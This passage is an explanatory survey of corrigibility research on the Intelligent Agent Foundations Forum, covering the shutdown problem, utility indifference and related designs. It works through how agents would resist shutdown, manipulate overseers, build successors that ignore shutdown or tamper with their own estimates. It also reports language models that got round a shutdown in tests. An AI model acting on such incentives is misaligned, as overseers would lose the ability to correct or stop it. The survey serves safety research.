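# Corrigibility, utility indifference and value learning on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

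## The forum and the shutdown problem it worked on

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum was a website for mathematical research on how to design the goals of intelligent machines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran it from 2014 to 2018. Benja Fallenstein, then a MIRI researcher, built the software with Alice Monday and Elliott Jin. In a first post, *Welcome!*, Fallenstein explained that anyone could read the site but only invited members could write on it. MIRI launched the forum publicly on 20 March 2015 with *New forum for MIRI research*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) lists early posts by Fallenstein, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Jessica Taylor of MIRI were also among the main authors.

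The rules kept general machine learning off the site. In the comments on *New forum for MIRI research*, one reader called this an ivory tower. A contributor who worked for MIRI replied that safety is an easier problem if one assumes unlimited computing power, and that it is hard to say much about real machines before making some progress on the easier version. That attitude explains why so many posts work with tiny, exact models. By 2018 the site had become hard to maintain, and Arnold (2018), in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, added that it served a single school of research when the schools needed to talk to each other. Its successor, the AI Alignment Forum, opened on 29 October 2018. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, reported that the LessWrong team worked with MIRI to import all the old posts and forward the old addresses.

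Fallenstein's digest of 21 March 2015 lists a wide range of early posts on controlling an agent, most of them by Armstrong. One proposed an oracle, a system that only answers questions, which predicts what would happen if it gave no answer and so gains nothing by influencing its readers. Another described an agent whose only job is to write a second agent. The designers then add random noise to the second agent's goal, in the hope that the first agent will write something moderate. A third described an agent that thinks it equally likely that tomorrow it will want to maximise some quantity or to minimise it, and that therefore has reason today only to gather resources. In each case the designer tries to change what the agent has reason to do, rather than take the more obvious approach of confining it. The shutdown problem, the simplest example of this kind, is to design a useful agent that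 stops when someone presses a button and that tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press.

### Why a fixed goal is a reason to resist

A utility function assigns a number to every possible course of events, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. Suppose the number is how many letters get delivered. Fewer letters will be delivered if somebody switches the agent off, so the agent ranks that future below one in which it keeps working, even though survival is not part of the utility function. The agent also ranks a future lower if its goal will be changed to delivering parcels, because it judges that future by its current utility function and fewer letters would arrive.

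Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, point out in the workshop paper *Corrigibility* (2015) that it does not help if the agent knows its programmers meant to give it a different goal. That knowledge improves the agent's predictions but does not change how it ranks outcomes, and it may make matters worse by giving the agent a reason to hide the mismatch. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps attempts to correct it, change its goal or switch it off. Simple programs are corrigible without special effort, but problems arise when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button.

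Soares, posting as So8res (2014), introduced the paper in *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*. A reader doubted that this situation would last long enough to matter, because a self-improving machine might quickly go from too weak to manipulate anyone to too strong to repair. Soares replied that the period in between might well be short by default, and that the research aims to make it as long as possible.

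A more recent paper, Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), objects to the argument itself on the grounds that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals and still conflict with its goals as a whole, for instance if they include respect for what people want. So the step from "staying on is useful for most goals" to "most agents will avoid shutdown" needs a premise about what else the agent values. This is a fair objection to predictions of how future systems will behave. It matters less for the design problem, which assumes that the programmers may have got the goal wrong, and their mistake could be in the part about respecting people.

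Experiments with language models are inconclusive. Thorstad reviews a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply cut this to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively, and researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance vanished in three leading models once they were told how to shut themselves down. The first result matches the simple argument's prediction for an agent with a task to finish. The later results would not be expected of an agent with a fixed goal unrelated to obedience, so these models are poor examples of the agent in the argument.

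### The three-step model and its five conditions

The model in *Corrigibility* has three steps:

- The agent takes a first action, a₁.
- The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, that tells it which.
- The agent takes a second action, a₂.

The agent assigns each observation a probability that depends on its first action. The model represents manipulation through this dependence, since the first action can change the chance of a press. The agent plans backwards by working out which a₂ would maximise its utility after each combination of a₁ and o, then picking the a₁ with the highest expected utility, assuming it will make those second choices.

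The programmers bring two utility functions. The first, u, is their attempt at stating what they want done, and they do not trust it. The second, v, rewards shutting down safely. The task is to combine them into one function U, which the agent maximises, and Soares and colleagues set five conditions on it:

1. U must give the agent reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U must not give it reason to prevent a press.
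3. U must not give it reason to press the button itself, or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. U must give it reason to build subagents and successor agents (any new agent, subsystem or modified version of itself) only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent should maximise u.

The problem would be easy without condition 5, because a machine that never does anything meets the other four. Conditions 2 and 3 rule out opposite errors, and much of the difficulty is in meeting both at once.

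In the comments on So8res's post, Yudkowsky listed some of the model's assumptions: the designers can write out the utility function in detail, the agent will keep that function when it modifies itself, and the function can still refer to an outside object, such as the button, as the agent's picture of the world changes. The paper also treats v as given, which its authors admit is unrealistic. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger bystanders if it dropped the controls of its cranes as soon as a shutdown signal arrived, and if it must first dismantle what it has built, parts of the agent have to keep running for days.

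Later researchers have mostly kept the five conditions. Nayebi (2026) restates them as the definition of corrigibility, and the design in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) meets conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5, with an extension for condition 4. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) also keeps the order of events (a decision, a human request, a second decision), but its test of success is whether the outcome's expected value for the human is at least zero. Besides obeying, the agent must keep people well enough informed to ask for a shutdown when they need one, and the shutdown itself must do no harm. The five conditions do not require the agent to keep people informed in this way.

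### Penalties and uncertainty

The 2015 paper rejects two quick fixes. One is to subtract points for deception, blocking the button, building agents without buttons and so on. But an agent that maximises u, and believes its programmers intended something else, still gains if they keep thinking all is well. The penalty only leads it to search for ways of shaping their beliefs that the code doesn't define as deception. Soares and colleagues add that the search is objectionable even if it finds nothing, because the programmers have then built a machine that looks for ways to harm them and are counting on it to fail. They compare this to fitting a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread.

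The other fix is to leave the agent unsure of its goal and let it learn from evidence. Such an agent will change its mind about what to do, but it will not accept a correction to the procedure by which it learns, and that may be where the mistake is. The paper gives a deliberately crude example. Programmers tell an agent to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, and assume that if it does something alarming they can show their dissatisfaction. The agent has reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It also has reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop the drugging, because the drugging increases satisfaction as the agent measures it.

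In the "off-switch game" of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent that tries to serve a person's utility, but is unsure what that utility is, accepts being switched off because the person's request is evidence that stopping is best. The game belongs to a family of models called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents cases in which the programmers made an error in the range of reward functions the agent considers, and the agent's incentive to obey disappears. Uncertainty about the goal therefore protects against the mistakes the programmers allowed for, while a shutdown button is meant to handle the rest.

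### A fixed reward for shutting down

The simplest way to combine u and v into U is by cases. If nobody presses the button, U equals u. If somebody does, U equals a constant c when the agent shuts down and some lower number when it does not. An agent that sees the button pressed will then shut down, which meets condition 1. Whether it meets the other conditions depends on the size of c.

This is a little surprising, because the size of c doesn't affect the preferences v represents on its own. Any c above the lower number ranks shutting down over carrying on, and adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive one leaves its preferences unchanged. Once v and u are in the same formula, however, c sets how much the world where the button is pressed counts relative to the world where it isn't.

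Take a default action that is worth 10 under u if the button stays unpressed, and suppose the chance of a press is then 0.5. The agent could instead do something manipulative, which costs it a little effort and so is worth only 9, but which cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. The expected utilities are:

- default action: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c
- preventing the press: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c

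The second is larger whenever c is below 7.75. This is an instance of the paper's Theorem 1, that there is always some threshold below which the agent takes a less valuable action to prevent the press. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which c is high enough that the agent tries to cause the press. If the manipulative action, still worth 9, raises the chance of a press to 0.9, its expected utility is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c, or 0.9 + 0.9c, which is higher than the default's whenever c is above 10.25.

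Soares and colleagues think the second failure could be very dangerous. An agent that cannot reach its own button, and stands to gain a large c, may deliberately do harm so that its programmers will press it. Thorstad drops condition 3 with a different case in mind, where an agent's further actions would be catastrophic and it is right to encourage people to stop it. The two positions are compatible, because a large c rewards the agent for the press whether or not there is anything to stop.

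Between 7.75 and 10.25 the agent leaves the button alone, but only because neither kind of manipulation is worth its price. If k is the cost of manipulating, measured in u, the safe range in this example runs from 10 − 2.25k to 10 + 0.25k:

| Cost of manipulation | Agent pays to prevent a press if c is below | Agent pays to cause a press if c is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.75 | 10.25 |
| 0.1 | 9.775 | 10.025 |
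| 0.01 | 9.9775 | 10.0025 |

The range is lopsided because the utility lost by manipulating counts only when the button isn't pressed, which happens nine times in ten after the action that prevents a press and once in ten after the action that causes one. As this loss shrinks, both limits approach 10, the value of the default action. A capable agent would presumably lose little by manipulating, so the design leaves the least room for error with capable agents, where errors matter most.

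Setting c to exactly 10 works in the example. In general, Soares and colleagues set it to the most utility the agent could get with the button unpressed. The programmers would have to know that figure when they build the agent, and it would have to stay constant. Suppose the agent wins a lottery and its default action is now worth 100. With c still at 10, the default has an expected utility of 55, while preventing the press, which sacrifices 1 unit of utility, has an expected utility of 90.1. If the agent's prospects worsen instead, the same constant gives it a reason to get itself switched off.

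The theorems cover actions that are worse according to u but change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. The paper does not equate these actions with manipulation, because some of them are welcome. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a new subagent obey shutdown commands, which would reassure the programmers and make a press less likely.

The dilemma also arises without this particular formula. Thorstad sets out a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024, about an agent that can leave a button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are orderly in several standard ways and that it does not care about tampering with the button in itself. If the agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably prevent the press. If it has the opposite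 preference, it will reliably cause the press. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down should make the agent think it more likely that carrying on will end badly, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent to tampering after they have asked it to stop. Both replies rely on the agent already caring about the right things. In the 2015 model, u is fixed and possibly wrong, and a press gives the agent no information about what u should have been.

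### Whether another formula would escape

The paper's next design, utility indifference, replaces the constant with a term that varies with the agent's expectations, but it also fails, in different ways. Its formula is linear, using u in one case and v plus a correction in the other. The physicist Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein whether the same bad consequences would follow from every U that makes an agent maximise u until the button press and v afterwards, including non-linear combinations of u and v.

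Fallenstein replied on the forum that the question is either trivial or underspecified. When the agent chooses its second action, it knows whether the button has been pressed, so it should maximise v if it has and u if it has not. But it chooses its first action before it knows, and "maximise u until the press" can then mean more than one thing. The paper's design implies one reading, on which the agent picks the action with the highest expected u, conditional on nobody pressing the button. Together with the rule for the second action, this determines the agent's behaviour in every situation in the model. Many functions U produce this behaviour, and some may be non-linear, but the same choices have the same consequences. On this reading, using a non-linear U therefore does not change the consequences, and there is hardly anything to prove.

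One can also reject the reading and have the agent choose its first action by some other rule, which may avoid the bad consequences. But Tegmark's question has no mathematical answer until someone specifies which rules still count as maximising u before the button is pressed. Fallenstein considered that a philosophical matter, which no theorem could decide.

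## How a compensating term makes an agent indifferent to its off button

Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward for shutting down with a compensating term. The agent recalculates this term as its prospects change, so that it always expects as much utility if the button is pressed as if it isn't. The idea predates the five conditions. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign of defection.

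A clever AI would plan to take over the detonator, or the person, before defecting. But if it valued its own destruction exactly as highly as a successful defection, it would probably leave the detonator out of its plans, since a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail. Setting the two utilities equal by hand requires knowing what defection is worth to the AI, and anyone who knew that would do better to set that value to zero or minus infinity. Armstrong wanted a method that works on a utility function too complicated for people to understand.

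### Shifting the worlds where the event happens

Let X be a random event with two outcomes, X = 1 and X = 0, and let X = 1 set off the explosives with very high probability. Armstrong groups the possible worlds in which X takes place by their history up to that moment. Each group E then splits into E₁, the worlds where X = 1, and E₀, the worlds where X = 0. Worlds in E₀ keep their utility. For worlds in E₁ the new utility is

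U(world) = u(world) − (average of u over E₁) + (average of u over E₀),

with the averages weighted by probability. Suppose that after some history the worlds with X = 0 average 10, while X = 1 leads to two equally likely worlds worth 0 and 2, which average 1. The shift adds 9 to both, so they become 9 and 11 and average 10. The agent still prefers the second of them to the first by the same margin, but it no longer gains or loses by the outcome of X. Armstrong proves that, up to the moment of X, such an agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability that X = 1.

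Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment, because the probability of such an event stays constant. An event that is random only because nobody knows the answer yet is riskier, since the AI might work out beforehand that X = 1 is certain. E₀ would then contain only impossible worlds, the average over them would be zero divided by zero, and the program might do anything.

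People could not sort all possible worlds by history, so the AI would have to do it, which is dangerous while it is also improving itself and its picture of the world. Armstrong shows that the sorting can start out crude. As long as the probability of X is constant, the shift also works on groups that combine several histories, and the AI can refine the groups later. People with a simplified version of the utility function can check that the two averages match.

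Armstrong was more worried about self-improvement. An AI that rewrites its utility function would probably keep the shift, but it might also raise the utility of defecting in worlds where X never happens, which the shift doesn't affect.

### From a random event to a button

Soares and colleagues fitted the method to their three-step model. The event is now the button press, whose probability, unlike that of X, depends on the agent's first action a:

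- If nobody presses the button, U = u.
- If somebody does, U = v + f(a), where f(a) = E[u given no press] − E[v given press].

Both expectations assume that the agent has taken action a. The first part of f is a bonus equal to what the agent would have expected under u if the button were not pressed, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second part is a penalty equal to what the agent expects under v, which removes its reason to cause a press. In a model with many steps, f needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

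The term f can be computed without circularity, even though it depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. When the agent chooses its second action, it has already taken the first, so f(a) is a constant and doesn't change its preferences. After a press, the agent therefore picks whatever is best under v. One can work out the second actions from v alone and then compute f.

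It follows directly that an agent that sees the button pressed acts like a v-maximiser and shuts down (Theorem 3). Theorem 4 holds because, for each first action a, the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. Without a press it expects E[u given no press]. With a press it expects E[v given press] + f(a), in which the v terms cancel and leave E[u given no press]. The agent therefore ranks its first actions by E[u given no press] alone, regardless of how likely a press is, which is the rule Fallenstein described to Tegmark. By Theorem 5, this means that before a press the agent acts exactly like a u-maximiser that believes nobody will press the button.

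In the earlier example, the default action was worth 10 under u and manipulation was worth 9. If shutting down is worth 0 under v, then f is 10 after the default action and 9 after manipulation. The expected utilities are also 10 and 9, however manipulation changes the chance of a press. After the lottery win, they are 100 and 99. The agent won't give up even 0.01 of u to change that chance, so there is no longer any need to find a constant c within the narrow safe range. This still falls short of conditions 2 and 3, because the agent can gain by arranging for presses to follow bad news.

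### The successor that ignores the button

Condition 4, on successor agents, fails outright. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent about to write the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent can write software that ignores shutdown commands (action A) or spend slightly longer writing software that obeys them (action B).

| | A: machinery ignores shutdown | B: machinery obeys shutdown |
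|---|---|---|
| Expected u without a press | 10 | 9.99 |
| Expected v after a press | −1000 | 0 |
| Compensating term f | 10 − (−1000) = 1010 | 9.99 − 0 = 9.99 |
| Expected U after a press | −1000 + 1010 = 10 | 0 + 9.99 = 9.99 |

The agent picks A even if a press is 99% likely. It would still pick A if runaway machinery were a thousand times worse under v, because f would grow to match. By Theorem 6, any gain in u outweighs any loss in v, whatever their sizes.

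*Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. It attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of v, which means that whatever makes shutdown go worse also raises the compensation for it. An agent that can rewrite its own code therefore has no reason to keep its shutdown function either.

Freezing f helps only temporarily. If f stayed at 9.99 for both actions, A would be worth −990.01 after a press, and the agent would choose B unless the chance of a press were below about one in 100,000. But a frozen f is the same as the constant c, so an agent whose prospects improve will try to keep its button from being pressed. Arbital adds that if f changes over time and the utility function doesn't account for this, the agent will disapprove of its own later versions, because they will use a different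 f.

Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between two of their own conditions. Condition 5, read strictly, requires the agent to behave before a button press exactly as a maximiser of u would, which means taking A for the extra 0.01, while Condition 4 requires it to take B. No formula can satisfy both, so somebody has to decide how much u the agent should give up to keep its successors obedient. An unlimited amount would be a bad answer, because the agent would then spend valuable resources repeatedly verifying that it could shut down. Soares and colleagues expected this problem to be harder to fix than the one about bad news, because compensating the agent for lost v is central to the method.

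They also say that Armstrong's own version, in a paper then forthcoming, avoids this failure, although it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. They don't show their working, and others disagree that it avoids the failure. Arbital attributes the failure to Armstrong's original report. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, likewise holds that Armstrong's agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands.

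In the discussion under a later post, *Double indifference is better indifference*, Armstrong explains that pressing the button starts a process that nearly always changes the goal from u to v but has a small chance of failing, and that the compensation is based on the case where it fails. This reintroduces the random event X, since the agent may influence the button but not the failure. A reader worked through the algebra for a simple case and found that the agent behaves like a u-maximiser who is certain the process will fail. This explains the bad gambles, because such an agent will bet at any odds against ever becoming a v-maximiser. But v no longer appears in the calculation, so the agent has no reason to choose B. The critics seem to be right, at least about this version.

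### Tampering with the estimate

The agent itself estimates the compensation, a problem that Armstrong's post on double indifference was written to address. Suppose an agent knows that its goal is due to change from u to v tomorrow. It expects 10 under u if the change fails and 4 under v if it succeeds, so its compensation will be 6 and its total 10. Today it could alter its own estimator so that tomorrow it will expect 50 under u and 0 under v. The compensation would then be 50, and since the agent today still expects 4 under v, it would judge the total to be 54. The agent is no longer indifferent to the change of goal, because altering the estimator raises its expected total only if the change goes ahead.

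The agent also needs the estimator for its later decisions, so it won't ruin it completely, but it can still distort it. Armstrong wrote that any real machine will only approximate the expectations in the formula, so changes to the approximation are "not inconceivable".

The remedy is a second layer of compensation, which the agent receives when its estimator changes. This layer covers only the change's effect on compensation, because covering the whole effect would also make the agent indifferent to acquiring a better estimator. The agent loses the future compensation it now expects with the new estimator and gains what the old estimator would have produced. In the example it loses 50 and gains 6, which brings the total back to 10. A new estimator is then worth having only if it leads to better decisions. Each of these compensation terms depends only on later ones, so the definition isn't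 circular, and the sums are finite at least when utilities are bounded and the number of changes is finite.

Some agents don't need the second compensating term. Armstrong calls a series of estimators sequentially unbiased if the expected value of each later estimate, calculated with the current estimator, equals the current estimate. Ordinary learning from evidence meets this condition: new evidence may move an estimate of 10 up to 12 or down to 8, but the agent can't expect it to rise on average. Working backwards from the last change of estimator, Armstrong proves that the second term is then always zero, so the original method is enough. The agent that plans to believe 50 violates the condition. Double indifference therefore matters for agents that can choose to mislead themselves. With or without it, the agent accepts only the changes of goal that its designers set it up to accept, and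 it resists any others.

### What has to be true for indifference to work

Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control*, work out what would have to hold for utility indifference to give any guarantee. They let v be a penalty for failing to shut down. For a suitable size of penalty, they prove that the method produces a "weakly shutdown instructable" agent. This agent obeys every shutdown request that actually arises and meets the two demands they add to obedience, an informed overseer and a harmless shutdown. The proof needs four assumptions:

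- Any first action that is best for u, supposing no shutdown request comes, leaves the person able and ready to ask for a shutdown when one is needed.
- After any such action the agent can still shut down, together with its subagents.
- Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that a shutdown request comes and some chance that it doesn't.
- Shutting down never does harm in expectation.

The first assumption concerns what the person knows, which f does nothing to protect. The second rules out the building site, where the best action for u creates machinery that nobody can stop. The third guards against Armstrong's zero divided by zero. So the designers have to secure most of what they wanted by other means, and the guarantee they get in return is weak. If the agent's own behaviour has ensured that no request will come, the guarantee doesn't cover what the agent would do if one came anyway.

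*Human Control* compares this with causal indifference, a variant that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. This agent adds the u it expects in an imagined case without a request to the v it expects in an imagined case with one. It ignores its own influence on which case occurs. Action A then scores 10 − 1000 = −990 and action B scores 9.99, so the agent picks B. The second assumption now requires only that some obedient course of action exists. The first assumption is still needed, because this agent also has no reason to keep people informed.

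### Giving up the complete ranking

All these designs assume that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Thornley drops this assumption. Instead of being indifferent between early and late shutdown, the agent has a gap in its preferences, which means that it prefers neither outcome even if one is slightly improved. With indifference, the slightest improvement to either outcome would create a preference, so f has to keep changing to prevent this, whereas a gap requires no such adjustment.

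The proposal is to train agents to prefer one course of events to another only when both have the same time until shutdown. Thornley shows that this, along with some conditions that competent agents should meet anyway, makes an agent "neutral", meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability between an early and a late shutdown. For example, a neutral agent that cares only about paperclips would not resist shutdown if resisting used up one paperclip.

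| | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. The neutral agent compares the options separately for each length, finds that allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both columns, and so allows it.

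A neutral agent acts as if it could not affect its chance of being shut down at each moment. Armstrong's agents act as if that chance were zero, and Thornley points out that they would make long-term investments even when a shutdown was almost certain to come first. Designers can set the probabilities a neutral agent acts on by choosing how much weight to give each trajectory length.

Thornley concedes that a neutral agent might still build new agents that resist shutdown, but replies that the easiest way for it to make a capable new agent is to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. Building a different kind would probably take a separate training process, which people could watch for. This may well be true of systems that consist of a long list of trained parameters, but the argument is about how hard new agents are to build, and it does not give the agent a reason to prefer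 B on the building site.

Neutrality also makes agents reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and a further $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance that it is shut down before earning the $100 is 99% if it steals and 1% if it works. Working therefore earns about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley answers that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to dislike theft, because it won't resist.

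Thorstad thinks the same indifference to length greatly reduces performance. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents in small grid games where they collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The agents learned to be nearly neutral and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. But a neutral agent is as likely to take the short game as the long one, even when the long one offers far more coins, and Thorstad notes that adding coins to the long game can make this loss arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness does not count this loss. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training, and Thorstad doubts that they are likely to.

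Another objection is that the gaps in the agent's preferences may not last. An agent with a gap between two options can be led through a series of trades, each acceptable to it, and end up with something worse than it started with. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to bind or modify themselves in ways that fill the gaps. Such an agent would then rank early and late shutdowns, and so have a reason to prevent or cause the button press.

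Sami Petersen replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with theorems showing that such agents need not follow strategies that leave them worse off. They can avoid doing so by remembering which options they have turned down and never settling for anything worse. That removes the pressure to fill the gaps in their preferences. A second pressure remains, because neutral agents also violate independence, another standard axiom, which exposes them to a different series of losing trades. Thornley grants that this might lead them to change their preferences, but expects the change to be difficult and to use up resources. A neutral agent would also choose the method that used the fewest resources, which would probably be in plain view, so people could then shut it down.

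## Choosing the case the agent is compensated against

The compensating term makes up for what the agent would have had under u if its goal had stayed the same. To calculate it, the agent needs a comparison case that describes how things would have gone without the change. The 2015 paper uses the worlds in which nobody presses the button. Armstrong's original idea uses worlds in which somebody presses it but the signal fails, and a later proposal uses what people would have chosen if the agent had done nothing.

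### Worlds where nobody presses the button

Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show what goes wrong with their own choice. Heads is worth 10 under u and tails is worth 0. The agent can watch the coin, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

With the paper's formula for f(a), an action is worth the u the agent expects given that the button isn't pressed. If the agent just watches, half of the worlds without a press are heads worlds, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, which presses the button when the coin lands tails, every world without a press is a heads world, so building the arm is worth 10. When the coin lands tails, the compensating term brings the agent's expected total to 10 as well. So the agent builds the arm, although heads is no more likely than before and the agent will now shut down half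 the time.

This is consistent with the theorem that the agent won't sacrifice any u to change the probability of a press. The agent gains by choosing which worlds the presses happen in, not by changing how likely a press is overall.

Fallenstein gave a more extreme example on the forum, in which an agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. The agent then values the ticket as if it were certain to win. Fallenstein called this an "infinite improbability drive", a phrase borrowed from Yudkowsky, because the agent acts as if it could make arbitrarily unlikely events happen, as long as something presses the button whenever they don't happen.

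An agent that can't reach its own button could get the same effect by committing itself to do something destructive after any bad news, so that people press the button. That violates condition 3. Condition 2 fails because the agent also gains by preventing a press after good news. If an arm that presses the button on heads is in place, leaving it there is worth 0 and removing it is worth 5. Soares and colleagues point out that programmers could have the same effect as the arm. If they would shut the agent down on seeing something that u counts as very good news, the agent has reason to change how they would react.

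Deciding in advance how much each case counts doesn't help. In the comments on *Double indifference is better indifference*, Taylor described an agent that makes staples if the button is pressed and paperclips if it isn't. Each case counts for half of the agent's score, whatever the agent does. The agent receives between 1 and 10 units of material at random, and each unit makes one object. An agent that ignores the button makes 5.5 objects on average. The best policy under the rule is to press the button only after receiving 10 units, which happens one time in ten but counts for half of the score. The staples case is then worth 10 and the paperclips case averages 5, so the policy scores 7.5.

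Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever action would be the best news about the world. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent might consider what would happen if the button stayed unpressed, rather than what is true in the worlds where it stays unpressed, but they leave the details to later work.

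### Worlds where the signal fails

Armstrong's original method came close to this, since it bases the compensation on the rare presses whose signal fails to arrive. But Armstrong first answered Taylor's paperclip example differently, by calculating the compensation separately for each amount of material. An agent that has 3 units when the button is pressed gets what an agent with 3 units could expect, so it can't gain by having the button pressed when it is unlucky. Taylor then changed the example so that the agent doesn't know the amount. In the new version, the agent builds a successor and sleeps for the rest of the game. The successor receives 1 to 10 units, which can only be made into paperclips, and it can press a button that changes the sleeping agent's goal from paperclips (u) to staples (v).

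A successor that never presses the button makes 5.5 paperclips on average. Suppose the agent instead builds one that presses the button if it gets 5 units of material or fewer, and then makes 42 staples, which require no material. When this successor doesn't press the button, it has 6 to 10 units and makes 8 paperclips on average. The compensating term is therefore 8 − 42, and the expected total after a press is 42 + 8 − 42 = 8. The plan scores 8 whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent prefers it to building a successor that never presses the button, which scores 5.5.

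Armstrong's comparison case removes the gain. In the worlds where the successor presses the button and the signal fails, it has 1 to 5 units and makes 3 paperclips on average. The plan now scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, the same as never pressing. The comparison case contains the same bad luck that led to the press, so the agent can't escape it by pressing.

Such an agent plans as if the signal were certain to fail. Fallenstein pointed out that this works only if the agent cannot influence the failure. Otherwise it could make sure that the button gets pressed and arrange for the signal to fail only if the agent wins the lottery, which would restore its improbability drive. Fallenstein saw no way to build such a drive if the failure is independent of everything else, but was not sure that this could be proved impossible.

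Even then, the agent will take ruinous gambles. Suppose the signal fails once in 10¹⁰⁰ presses. Fallenstein imagined the agent promising a businessperson that it will have its button pressed, and proposing a bet. The agent hands over everything it owns if the signal arrives, and the businessperson, who owns ten times as much, hands over everything if the signal fails. The agent expects to win, but the businessperson accepts and almost certainly takes all the agent's money.

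In 2016 Taylor described two problems with causal indifference, using a version in which a hidden mechanism very rarely holds the button up whatever anybody does, and equally rarely pushes it down. The agent counts only u in the worlds where the mechanism holds the button up and only v in the worlds where the mechanism pushes it down, and ignores all other worlds. The agent has no reason to press or guard the button, because it can't change the button's position in any world it counts.

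The first problem Taylor raises is that the agent takes bad bets. In the worlds that matter to the agent, whether the button goes down is unrelated to whether anyone wanted to press it. Anyone with ordinary beliefs can offer the agent bets that exploit this.

The second problem, which Taylor credited to Yudkowsky, is that people may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs, after the button fails. This lowers u in the worlds the agent cares about. Suppose u is 10 if people leave the agent alone and 2 if they bomb it, and there is an even chance they will want to stop it. If the agent doesn't interfere, it expects 6 in the worlds where the button is held up. If it can spend 1 unit on manipulating people so that they never turn to bombs, it expects 9. It doesn't help that the mechanism rarely holds the button up, because the agent ignores the worlds where the button works normally.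 One could tell people not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor thought this brittle and unrealistic.

Taylor attributed both problems to the agent ignoring nearly all of the real probability. Armstrong came to see the reaction to a failed button as the more troublesome problem, because the false beliefs distort only bets that depend on the rare event.

### Worlds where the agent does nothing

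People who press a button that doesn't work may press it again, panic, or look for another way to shut the agent down. Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, therefore stopped using the failed signal as the case the agent is compensated against. The agent should instead be indifferent between people choosing u and people choosing v, rather than between a successful and a failed change of goal. The difficulty is doing this without bringing back the improbability drive.

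Armstrong again uses a lottery as an example. People will later decide whether the agent should maximise u or v, and if the agent does nothing, each choice is equally likely. The agent also holds a ticket with a 0.1 chance of winning. If it wins, then once people have decided, it can spend the money to raise the chosen utility to 1. Without the money, u stays at 0 and v at 0.5.

By default the agent can expect 0.1 if people choose u and 0.55 if they choose v, an average of 0.325. Without any compensation it would force people to choose v and expect 0.55. (Armstrong's post also gives a figure of 0.525, which is the expected level of v whichever goal people choose.)

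The agent also has a subtler option, which is to arrange things so that people choose u if and only if the ticket wins. Then u is worth 1 whenever people choose it, and v is worth 0.5 whenever people choose that. Armstrong tries two ways of compensating the agent:

- Topping up v to whatever u is worth when people choose u. The manipulation then scores 1.
- Restoring the original odds, so that u and v count for half each however the agent has shifted the choice. The manipulation then scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

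Both scores are far above 0.325, so both methods reward the agent for tying people's decision to the ticket.

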